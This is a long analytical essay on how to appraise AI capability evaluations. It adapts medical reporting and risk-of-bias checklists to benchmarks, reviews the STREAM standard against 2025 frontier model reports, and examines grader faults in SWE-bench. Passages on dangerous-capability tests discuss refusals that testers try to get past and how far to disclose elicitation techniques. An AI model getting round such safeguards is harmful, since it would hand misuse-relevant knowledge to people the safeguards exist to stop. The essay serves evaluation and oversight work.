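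The typical paper does seem to test a model behind the best available, but a gap of 10.45 points looks like the high end of what the evidence supports. The evidence that the gap is growing is stronger, since it grew under every assumption about dates, and by 4.07 points a year in the main analysis. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports a similar trend using a simpler measure. In its collection of medical papers, the average time between a model's release and a study's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026.

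The labelling also has weaknesses. The two coders had planned to stop and revise their method if their kappa for agreement on which model a paper was mainly about fell below 0.80. It was 0.68, but they carried on. They later replaced their judgement with a fixed rule, choosing the model with the highest ECI, and disclosed the departure from their plan.

Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show that any paper is wrong, because a paper that accurately measures an old model remains accurate. Gringras and Salahshoor make the same point: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not rerun any of the studies on newer models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. Similarly, if a paper does not report a setting, that does not prove the researchers chose a bad one.

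The audit also provides little evidence about developers' own model reports, because it excluded papers that tested only unreleased or in-house models and work that was neither peer-reviewed nor on a major preprint server. Developers normally report on their newest model, so lag should be less of a problem in these reports, at least on the day of publication. Readers still need to know the test conditions and the comparator, and the claim still needs to be no broader than the test.

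### VERSIO-AI

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that report what a model can do:

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Identifying the model | 1. Exact version<br>2. Provider and access method<br>3. Dates of access or evaluation |
| Tier and comparison | 4. Tier within the model family, and why the authors chose it<br>5. Whether the claim concerns the frontier, models in deployment or one tier<br>6. Comparator, including its type and version |
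| Test conditions | 7. Reasoning on or off<br>8. Reasoning effort or budget<br>9. Tools and retrieval<br>10. Surrounding software and multi-turn structure<br>11. Prompting strategy |
| Evaluation and interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs per item<br>13. Whether the conclusions match the evidence |

Reporting the core items, 1, 5 and 7, would take about two sentences in most papers. Under the proposal, journals would reject without review any paper that lacks them. The core omits the evaluation date, which is odd given how much trouble missing dates caused the audit. A separate specification for the checklist requires both the date and the version, and the researchers say they have not yet reconciled the two rules. VERSIO-AI is still a draft open to public comment.

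Nine of the 13 items in VERSIO-AI describe a single element of PICOTS, the index model and its test conditions. One concerns the comparator, one the date, and two the scope of the conclusion. No item is devoted to what the tasks were, whom they represent or how the evaluators scored them. A paper could satisfy all 13 items and still leave the reader unsure what "clinical diagnosis" meant, so an appraiser would need to use VERSIO-AI together with PICOTS.

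Medicine already has several reporting checklists for AI, and the case for another depends on what they leave out. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that each was written for a particular kind of study: CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy studies, DECIDE-AI for early trials of decision support, and TRIPOD+AI and its language-model version, TRIPOD-LLM, for prediction models. None of these fits the most common kind of capability test, in which researchers give an existing chatbot a set of questions and count the right answers, with no randomised trial or prediction model. Gringras and Salahshoor also argue that the medical checklists do not cover the full set of test conditions, such as reasoning mode and surrounding software.

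In medicine, Bin Tareaf and colleagues think journals could instead fix the problem by enforcing existing rules, since CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD-LLM already require authors to identify the model. That seems right for medical trials, at least for reporting the model version. But enforcing CONSORT-AI would not help with papers on coding or law, and readers can't tell from the version whether reasoning was on. The simplest remedy may be the one Gringras and Salahshoor themselves prefer, which is to add the missing items to existing checklists and use VERSIO-AI alone only where no other checklist applies.

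### A sound study of the wrong system

Once the claim is clear, the appraiser can judge applicability by comparing the study's six rows with those for the intended use. Risk of bias is a separate judgement about whether the study measured its own subject correctly. CHARMS keeps the two separate even for individual facts, counting a study's dates, for example, towards applicability but not risk of bias.

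A hospital deciding in late 2026 whether to give its doctors a current AI assistant might find a trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without GPT-3.5. If the trial had plenty of cases, and the markers did not know which doctors had used the model, the risk of bias would be low and the hospital would have good reason to believe the result. Concern about applicability would still be high, because the hospital would be buying a very different system.

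Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 58 randomised trials that named a model in the title or abstract, and 62% of them had tested a model family that its developer no longer updates. Among preprints, the figure was 16%. Some of the trials may have tested newer models than the 62% suggests, because they put "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5 when counting.

The researchers blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, because trials of families still under development were no further behind than other studies of such families. But there were only 22 of these trials, and the comparison leaves out the trials most likely to have been affected by delay. For example, a team that chose GPT-3.5 when it was current and took two years to publish would be left out because it would count as having tested a discontinued model.

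Conversely, a test can be highly applicable but have a high risk of bias. Suppose the hospital tests the exact product it plans to buy, with the settings its doctors would use, on cases from its own specialties. If those cases came from a teaching website that was in the model's training data, the score is probably too high.

PROBAST+AI needs another applicability rating to appraise the GPT-3.5 trial properly. Its existing ratings cover participants, predictors and outcomes, and the trial might pass on all three. It has no separate rating for whether the model is the right one, presumably because someone appraising QRISK3 already knows which formula the GP will use. For AI, an appraiser should add a rating for whether the tested version and test conditions match the system people will actually use.

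The applicability rating will differ between readers and change over time. A clinic that still runs GPT-3.5 would find the trial applicable, while the hospital buying a new assistant would not. The trial's risk of bias is the same for both and does not change when a developer releases a new model. Anyone who publishes an applicability rating should therefore state the intended use and the date, and revisit the rating when the system changes.

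## Checking what the report discloses

Once the claim is written down, an appraiser looks for the facts needed to judge it, such as how many questions the test had, who marked the answers and which model version gave them. Anything the report leaves out will probably be rated "unclear". Medical authors have the TRIPOD checklists to remind them what to include. Since 2025, developers of frontier AI have had a comparable standard for one kind of safety evaluation, and some of the people who wrote it have applied it to real model reports.

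### The medical checklists

Eight of TRIPOD+AI's 52 sub-items apply only to building a model, so a team testing a finished model has 44 to address. Collins and colleagues say the checklist is mainly for non-generative models, though they expect many of its principles to apply to generative ones too.

Some of the assumptions behind the older checklists don't hold for language models. QRISK3 always gives the same patient the same risk, but a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently when asked again. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, which covers radiology research, gives this as one reason the earlier checklists fit poorly. Another is that these models learn from vast amounts of public text, so it is hard to be sure they haven't already seen the test data.

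*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to deal with this. Its checklist has 19 items and 50 sub-items, of which 32 apply to every study. Whether the rest apply depends on what the researchers did. For example, a team testing how well a model summarises hospital letters has to describe how it prepared the text, while a team using multiple-choice questions can skip that item.

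The new material is mostly about test conditions. Authors report the model's version and last training date, the prompts and how they arrived at them, the settings for generating text, and the computing power used. If a commercial model's developer has not published a detail, authors can say that it is unavailable. Researchers often leave these details out. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies in kidney medicine, found that many gave no details of their prompts and few shared their code.

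TRIPOD+AI requires authors to justify their sample size and give confidence intervals for their performance figures. The main TRIPOD-LLM checklist drops both of these useful requirements. Authors need only discuss statistical uncertainty among their study's limitations.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for model reports. Its first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model has chemical or biological abilities someone could misuse. It does not fully cover uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI, or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

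The group revised a checklist that one of them had written earlier, after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. TRIPOD+AI used a much heavier process, with 170 people in the first survey round and 200 in the second. The group's process was also much quicker, which is some advantage in a field that changes this fast.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test. Meeting a criterion's minimum requirement earns half a point, and meeting its fuller requirement earns a whole point. A developer that compares its model with human experts, for instance, earns half a point for giving their number and qualifications, and the other half for explaining how it recruited them. McCaslin and colleagues do not think outsiders have enough information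 to scrutinise a report unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

STREAM counts only what appears in the model report. A developer that uses a public benchmark must therefore repeat the human scores from the benchmark's original paper, or lose the points. TRIPOD+AI, by contrast, lets authors put details in a supplement or refer readers to a published protocol. STREAM's rule suits a reader who has one document and little time. It also means that a low score doesn't prove the information is secret, since some of it may be easy to find elsewhere.

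### Item by item

| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use and users | Intended use and users | The capability tested and the threat it relates to |
| Test cases | Source, dates, eligibility rules | Source, dates, content | Number, answer format, one example |
| Model | How the predictions were obtained | Name, version, last training date | Version, and how it differs from the one released |
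| Test conditions | Little beyond data preparation | Prompts, settings, computing power | Prompts, settings, tools, surrounding software, resource limits, active safeguards |
| Scoring | Assessors' qualifications, blinding | Assessors' qualifications, instructions, agreement | Graders' qualifications, recruitment, blinding, agreement; for AI graders, the model, its instructions and any checks on it |
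| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals | Discussion only | Confidence intervals or similar, number of runs |
| Comparison | Existing models | Other models, humans | Human scores and how people were tested, or a reason for having none |
| Overlap of training and test data | Differences between the two datasets | Oldest and newest text in each | Not covered |
| Funding and conflicts of interest | Covered | Covered | Only the affiliations of graders and answer-key writers |
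| Plans made in advance | Protocol, registration | The same, but only for tests in healthcare settings | Whether the developer registered its thresholds and interpretations |
| Conclusions | Interpretation, limitations | Interpretation, limitations | Risk level, evidence that would change it, time for review, disagreements |

Many TRIPOD items apply to AI evaluations if tasks take the place of patients. Rules about which patients were eligible become rules about which questions the developer picked from a longer test. The equivalents of missing data are refusals, crashes and runs that hit a time limit. STREAM covers refusals but has no criterion for the other two. Blinding applies almost unchanged, because a grader who knows that a machine wrote an answer may mark it differently.

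Other items, such as those on follow-up, treatment and patient involvement in the design, have no real counterpart in a benchmark test. Ethical approval doesn't apply to a benchmark test either, but it would matter in an uplift study, which has human participants. TRIPOD+AI's items on fairness do have an obvious counterpart, which is whether a model performs worse in some languages or for some groups of users. STREAM leaves this out, which is reasonable for a test of weapons knowledge but would not be for a test of a medical assistant.

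STREAM's additions mostly come from how developers use the results. A test of dangerous capabilities helps developers decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, so readers need to know what score would have changed that decision. In an example McCaslin and colleagues made up, a developer treats a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, as strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would lead to further testing. The developer must also say whether it set the threshold before or after seeing the results. A score below a threshold chosen afterwards is much weaker evidence, because the developer could have put the threshold just above the model's score.

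The criterion on safeguards addresses a problem that risk scores like QRISK3 don't have. A model may fail a question about pathogens because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to refuse, and the score is the same either way. If the model refused, someone who finds a way around the refusals may still get the answer. Developers therefore have to report which safeguards were active and how hard the testers tried to get past them.

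Neither STREAM nor VERSIO-AI, the draft checklist for research papers, covers contamination. TRIPOD-LLM helps a little, because the dates reported under it can show that a leak was possible, for example when the test questions date from 2023 and the training text runs to 2025. None of the three standards has an item on evaluation awareness.

STREAM also has no general item on conflicts of interest. Such an item could be useful even in a developer's report on its own model, because outside evaluators can have a financial relationship with the developer too. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, includes conflicts of interest in the minimum that every evaluator should disclose.

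### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available. Other companies had published too little to compare, or nothing.

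For most tests, two of the three researchers scored every criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. All three also co-wrote STREAM, so the study does not show whether outsiders would apply the criteria the same way.

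No report came close to meeting the standard for any test:

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The reports did better taken together, at least partly meeting 16 of the 23 criteria and fully meeting eight of those for at least one test. Each company could have improved its report by including what the others disclosed. For example, all three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the research organisation SecureBio. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

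Seven criteria were not met by any report. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions about the model's abilities.

Reed and colleagues also show how much a missing detail can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and found that the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. This comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Even so, a reader worried about misuse would want to know that the model was anywhere near expert level.

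OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score on the virology test, 59%. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had apparently missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI did say which version it had used, and without that detail readers would have had trouble explaining why the two sets of results differed. It could not have flagged its choice as a departure from SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the report.

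The example from Claude 4 is a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic described the test's subject in general terms, so a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. One example question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would probably have been enough to show which.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies were not trying to meet it. They have also released many models since. The scores are a useful record of what careful developers disclosed in spring 2025, but they should not be quoted as a description of current reports.

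### The Evaluation Cards audit

In a much larger and more recent study, *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects evaluation results of every kind from leaderboards, testing software and other public sources, and marks what information is missing. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

| Finding | Result | Out of |
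|---|---|---|
| Lacks at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Settings recorded when the developer reported the result | 0.0% | 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both sides |
| Settings recorded when an outside party reported it | 16.6% | The same 180 pairs |
| Median completeness of benchmark documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
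| Reported by one party only | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores from different organisations diverge by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups of comparable results |

The first finding is based on very few fields. Ordinary tests need only two: temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, need two more, a plan of the evaluation and its limits. No agent result in the collection had either. A result could have all these fields filled in and still be impossible to repeat, because they don't cover details such as the hardware used.

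The comparison between developers and outsiders is more informative than the overall figure because it covers the same models on the same benchmarks. Developers recorded fewer settings than outsiders, but even outsiders recorded only about a sixth of them. The comparison includes only 180 pairs, a tiny part of the collection.

These figures describe what reached the database, which may be less than what the evaluators published. If a developer reports the temperature in a long PDF but the database takes the score from a leaderboard, the temperature field may stay blank. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform using the same sources. They also acknowledge that their main source of results is incomplete, and that the missing results probably differ from the ones it includes.

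The median completeness of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields in the system's template, seems to be low mainly because most of the benchmarks had no benchmark card yet. Much of the template is filled in from these cards, which another system generates automatically from a benchmark's paper and other documents. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, and some of the others may have good papers. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has results, those with a card were 93% complete and those without were 11% complete.

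Results reported by "one party only" usually come from someone other than the developer. Of GPT-5's 213 results, 186 came from outside organisations. Results that only the developer had reported made up 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The problem is that hardly anyone repeats anyone else's test, so errors are unlikely to be found.

When organisations do test the same model, they often report different scores. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so a gap that wide may mean the two organisations tested different ones.

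The divergence figure of 51.9% covers only the 181 cases in which the system could compare scores on the same metric. The figure is 7.2% as a share of all the roughly 900 pairs that more than one party had reported. The larger number is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small and probably unusual sample. The 5% threshold also does not allow for chance, and two honest evaluators could easily differ by more than that on a short test.

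### A full report of a bad test

Suppose a developer tests its model's knowledge of dangerous viruses with 20 easy questions from a public website. It reports the number of questions, the exact model version, the prompts, the confidence interval and the scores of five virologists. It also explains its threshold and prints a sample question. The report could earn nearly full marks on STREAM, although the questions were probably in the training data and are too easy to provide much evidence about dangerous skills.

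McCaslin and colleagues accept this. Their standard covers only the quality of reporting, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. The developer's openness lets a critic see that the test is poor. If the developer had written only that its model "performed below the level of concern on an internal virology evaluation", nobody outside the company could have found the problem.

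Completeness scores make this easy to forget. Reuel and colleagues warn that their own system could enable "safetywashing", in which developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation when it "measures only documentation adequacy". For this reason they don't give letter grades or set a pass mark, but they admit that they can't fully prevent the misreading. Another weakness of the score is that the checks on the automatically generated cards look for factual errors but not omissions, so a field can count as complete when its content is true but leaves out the main point.

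A total also treats all omissions as equal. On STREAM, a report loses as many points for not saying how long the safety team had to consider the results as for not saying which safeguards were active, although the second omission can make an evaluation score impossible to interpret. The list of missing items is therefore more useful to an appraiser than the number of them.

Poor disclosure doesn't prove that a test was poor, either. Anthropic's 33 questions may have been excellent.

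### When disclosure could help the wrong people

Developers who test AI models for weapons knowledge have to worry that describing their methods will help someone cause harm. Medical researchers seldom have this problem, though they do withhold patient records to protect privacy. A detailed report could reveal which prompts get past a model's safeguards, or which steps in making a pathogen it explains well. Even a vague report might draw attention to a possibility that some readers had not considered.

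The industry's answer is to tell different audiences different things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an association of leading AI developers, proposes three tiers for tests of biological capabilities:

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, who took part, models tested, sample tasks, analysis methods, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Detailed threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation techniques |
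| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test questions |

This is a reasonable reply to the objection, and it still gives the public a good deal of information. It also weakens one possible excuse for the gaps in the 2025 reports. The Forum recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. All three companies whose reports had no example questions are members of the Forum.

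Elicitation is harder. STREAM asks for prompts, tools and resource limits in the public report, while the Forum would share the details only with trusted networks. The Forum reports that many experts wanted them made public, but that there was not enough agreement. As a compromise, it suggests publishing how many hours testers spent and the general type of technique they used. That would help a little, but hours are a poor measure of the testers' skill.

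McCaslin and colleagues suggest a way to handle details that really are too dangerous to publish. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the model report. The developer then gets credit for the item under STREAM. Readers still have to trust that body, and a statement that it received the details is much less useful than a statement that it examined them and found the elicitation adequate.

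The tiers also depend on the test results. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum says researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level. This makes sense for any single model, but it could leave the public record with full accounts of reassuring tests and almost nothing about alarming ones. Some experts the Forum consulted would ask for more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to check that claim most closely, and publishing the evidence for it should carry less risk if it is true.

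Evaluators can also withhold questions to protect the test. The AAIMES Network advises them to keep a large part of their questions private to reduce the risk of contamination, and suggests that they instead describe how they wrote and checked the hidden questions. An appraiser can accept this description as a substitute, but should record "withheld, with a reason" separately from "not stated", and note whether anyone independent has seen the missing material.

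## Judging the tasks, test conditions and scoring

Once appraisers have the facts about a test, they must judge them. They can apply the first three domains of PROBAST+AI to an AI evaluation by replacing participants with tasks, predictors with inputs and test conditions, and the outcome with scoring.

The table shortens the eleven questions in the evaluation half of the tool and gives a possible AI version of each. As in the original, a "yes" answer suggests low risk.

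| No. | PROBAST+AI | AI version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Appropriate data sources? | Did the tasks come from a source that suits the claim? | Transfers |
| 1.2 | Appropriate study design? | Does the study include the comparison that the claim relies on? | Needs rewording |
| 1.3 | Representative participants? | After all selection and exclusions, do the tasks represent the work in the claim? | Transfers |
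| New | | Do the tasks require the ability named in the claim, and little else? | Addition |
| 2.1 | Predictors measured alike for everyone? | Did all the models compared face the same test conditions, or equally suitable ones? | Needs rewording |
| 2.2 | Preprocessing alike for everyone? | Did the model receive the tasks as real users would present them? | Needs rewording |
| 2.3 | Predictors assessed without knowledge of the outcome? | Did the task writers keep the answer out of the instructions? | Needs rewording |
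| 2.4 | Predictors available at the time of use? | Would every aid available in the test also be available in use? | Transfers |
| New | | Did the evaluators put enough effort into elicitation for the claim they make? | Addition |
| 3.1 | Outcome defined and assessed appropriately? | Does a pass mean that the model did the task, and a fail that it did not? | Transfers |
| 3.2 | Outcome assessed alike for everyone? | Did the same scoring rules apply to every task and model? | Transfers |
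| 3.3 | Outcome assessed without knowledge of predictors? | Were the graders unaware of which model wrote each answer, and unrelated to it? | Needs rewording |
| 3.4 | Suitable interval between predictors and outcome? | None | Fails |

The additions cover construct validity and elicitation, which someone appraising QRISK3 has little reason to worry about.

### Choosing the tasks

A benchmark's tasks are a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, and researchers often choose them because they are easy to get. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, each presenting a benchmark for language models. Of these benchmarks, 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% used such datasets in part. Only 17.1% included any randomly sampled tasks.

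Choosing test questions for convenience can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams taken without a calculator, where examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those questions is poor evidence of how it would cope with awkward numbers. An appraiser who knew where the exam questions came from would catch this when answering question 1.3.

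Task selection can also depend on earlier results. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released 642 coding tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and picked a "Hard" subset of 51 from those that at least two of five model families had failed. Haiku 5.5, one of the weaker models they tested, solved 87.2% of the full set and 52.9% of the subset. The subset helps tell models apart, but 52.9% is not an estimate of how often Haiku 5.5 would succeed at ordinary programming work.

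The source itself may be unsuitable (question 1.1). Many coding benchmarks reuse real bug reports and fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, points out that people wrote these for colleagues, often during long discussions, so the description, the fix and the tests don't always match. Moons and colleagues have a similar worry about registries and electronic health records, which hospitals don't collect primarily for research.

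Few AI evaluations follow participants over time, so the usual medical concerns about study design mostly don't apply. It is more useful to check whether the study includes the comparison its claim depends on. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues had a human baseline. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve on published scientific models, names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. That gap would bias a claim that agents outperform scientists, but not a claim that they beat the published models.

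### Construct validity

Readers can't judge whether a sample of tasks is representative without knowing what it is meant to represent, and benchmark papers are often vague about this. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the key. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics. Citing it as evidence of logical reasoning in general is problematic, because the questions also test reading and arithmetic.

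Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. This especially affects safety evaluations, because alignment benchmarks often target ideas such as "harmlessness" that have no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for poor formatting even if it had the ability being tested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

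These figures show how often researchers neglected the question, not how often their benchmarks were invalid. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat unreliable. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a version of kappa. The review covered only conference papers, so it left out the private tests that developers write for their own model reports.

Researchers can check construct validity with data as well as argument. Scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks from psychology to 56 AI benchmarks.

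PROBAST+AI has no question about whether the test matches the report's own claim, since medical outcomes seldom need one. For AI, a mismatch should count towards risk of bias, because the study has then measured its subject wrongly. If the test suits the report's claim but not the reader's purpose, the problem is applicability.

### Aids that exist only in the test

Predictors caused the fewest problems in the covid-19 review by Wynants and colleagues. Test conditions, their counterpart in AI evaluations, could easily be the worst of the three domains, because evaluators choose them.

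Question 2.4 fits AI very well. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that Dan and colleagues revised, come from software changes that programmers have already made, and the finished code is online. When the test still allowed internet access, one frontier model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved only 237 of those once the researchers blocked GitHub. Dan and colleagues also describe a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

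Real programmers use the web, so a coding test can reasonably allow internet access. But the model may then find the published fix for an old bug. New bugs don't have a published fix yet, so a model that relies on finding one will do worse in real use, just as a risk score will if it depends on information from an operation that hasn't happened yet.

Question 2.3 exists because someone who knows that a patient fell ill may record the patient's symptoms differently. In AI evaluations, a task writer who has seen the solution may similarly reveal part of it in the instructions. Dan and colleagues put 22 tasks in this category. The instructions for one specified which block of code to change inside which function, and the repaired version described only how the software should behave. Appraisers should be careful with this accusation, because automated reviewers made it often and the engineers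 who checked their work rejected it more than any other.

Consistency is not enough for question 2.2. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (2026), which presents a risk-of-bias tool for studies of medical chatbots, warns about researchers who correct patients' spelling or split a long message into separate questions. Even if they do this the same way for every message, which would satisfy the question's original wording, they may make the chatbot look better than it would be with real patients.

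### How much elicitation changes a score

PROBAST+AI has no question about elicitation, because effort makes no difference to a risk formula. Dan and colleagues measured how much one part of the setup matters for language models by running three of them on the same 642 tasks with three different sets of surrounding software:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in points | Hard tasks solved, of 51 |
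|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 0.9 | 43 to 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 41 to 45 |
| Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 21 to 32 |

The choice of software hardly mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Inkling did much worse with one of the three options, and it solved either 21 or 32 of the hard tasks depending on the software. The small differences for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 may not hold elsewhere, because both models scored close to the maximum and had little room to vary.

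Time limits can have a similar effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit in 78 runs. It still passed 65 of them, but the other 13 make up more than a third of its roughly 33 failures. It might have passed some of those 13 with more time.

How hard evaluators should try to get a high score depends on the claim. If a developer reports that its model cannot help someone make a weapon, the evaluators need to have tried hard. If the claim is about what ordinary customers will get from a product, weeks of expert tuning would make the score too high. There is no agreed standard for either case, but an appraiser can at least check whether the evaluators tried more than one setup and whether they read the failed attempts to see if the model failed for trivial reasons.

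Effort also matters when a report compares models. In the main results from Dan and colleagues, most Claude and GPT models ran in their own developers' software, while Gemini, Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight models ran in a simple general-purpose program. This would get a "no" under the original wording of question 2.1. But identical software isn't necessarily fairer, since it may suit one model better than another. Dan and colleagues sensibly report each result as the score of a system, meaning a model together with its software and effort setting. These results don't support a ranking of the models alone.

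### Graders that make mistakes

Question 3.1 matters more for AI evaluations than it does in medicine. Hospital records are rarely wrong about whether a patient died, but programs that mark AI answers make mistakes much more often, both accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones.

The best-studied example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix, called a patch, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and removing those with serious problems.

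Many faults remained after that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One, for example, required a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

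OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% applies to those tasks, not the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. This choice also made the audit likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass tasks with such tests.

In their paper *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for lenient tests. They used language models to write plausible but wrong patches, and then to write tests that would reject them. The top 30 systems on the leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these, or 19.78%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In one task, 25 patches worked when a database password was text but failed when it was a number, a case the original tests did not cover.

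Added tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found new tests that depended on details of the official fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests before calculating their main results. Even so, some of the 2,184 patches may be correct.

Both audits could be right. Strict tests make scores too low and lenient tests make them too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, because they affect different tasks and models. An appraiser could confidently rate SWE-bench Verified's scoring at high risk of bias without knowing whether a given model's score was too high or too low.

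OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro and estimating that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. The best models had already reached 80.3%, so they must have been passing some of the broken tasks.

Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. That share includes 223 tasks in which only grading files changed, and it does not measure how many scores were wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that another team revised 102 of the tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

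Dan and colleagues checked their rewritten instructions in a way worth copying. After one engineer rewrote an instruction, a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution, solved the task from the new text alone. The rewritten version went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, the tests required an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the instruction left out this requirement. No system had ever passed that task, but all five systems tested passed once the instruction included the requirement.

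With the repairs in place, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks. A benchmark with scores this high can no longer separate the best models, a problem known as saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Saturation makes a score less informative but does not bias it.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

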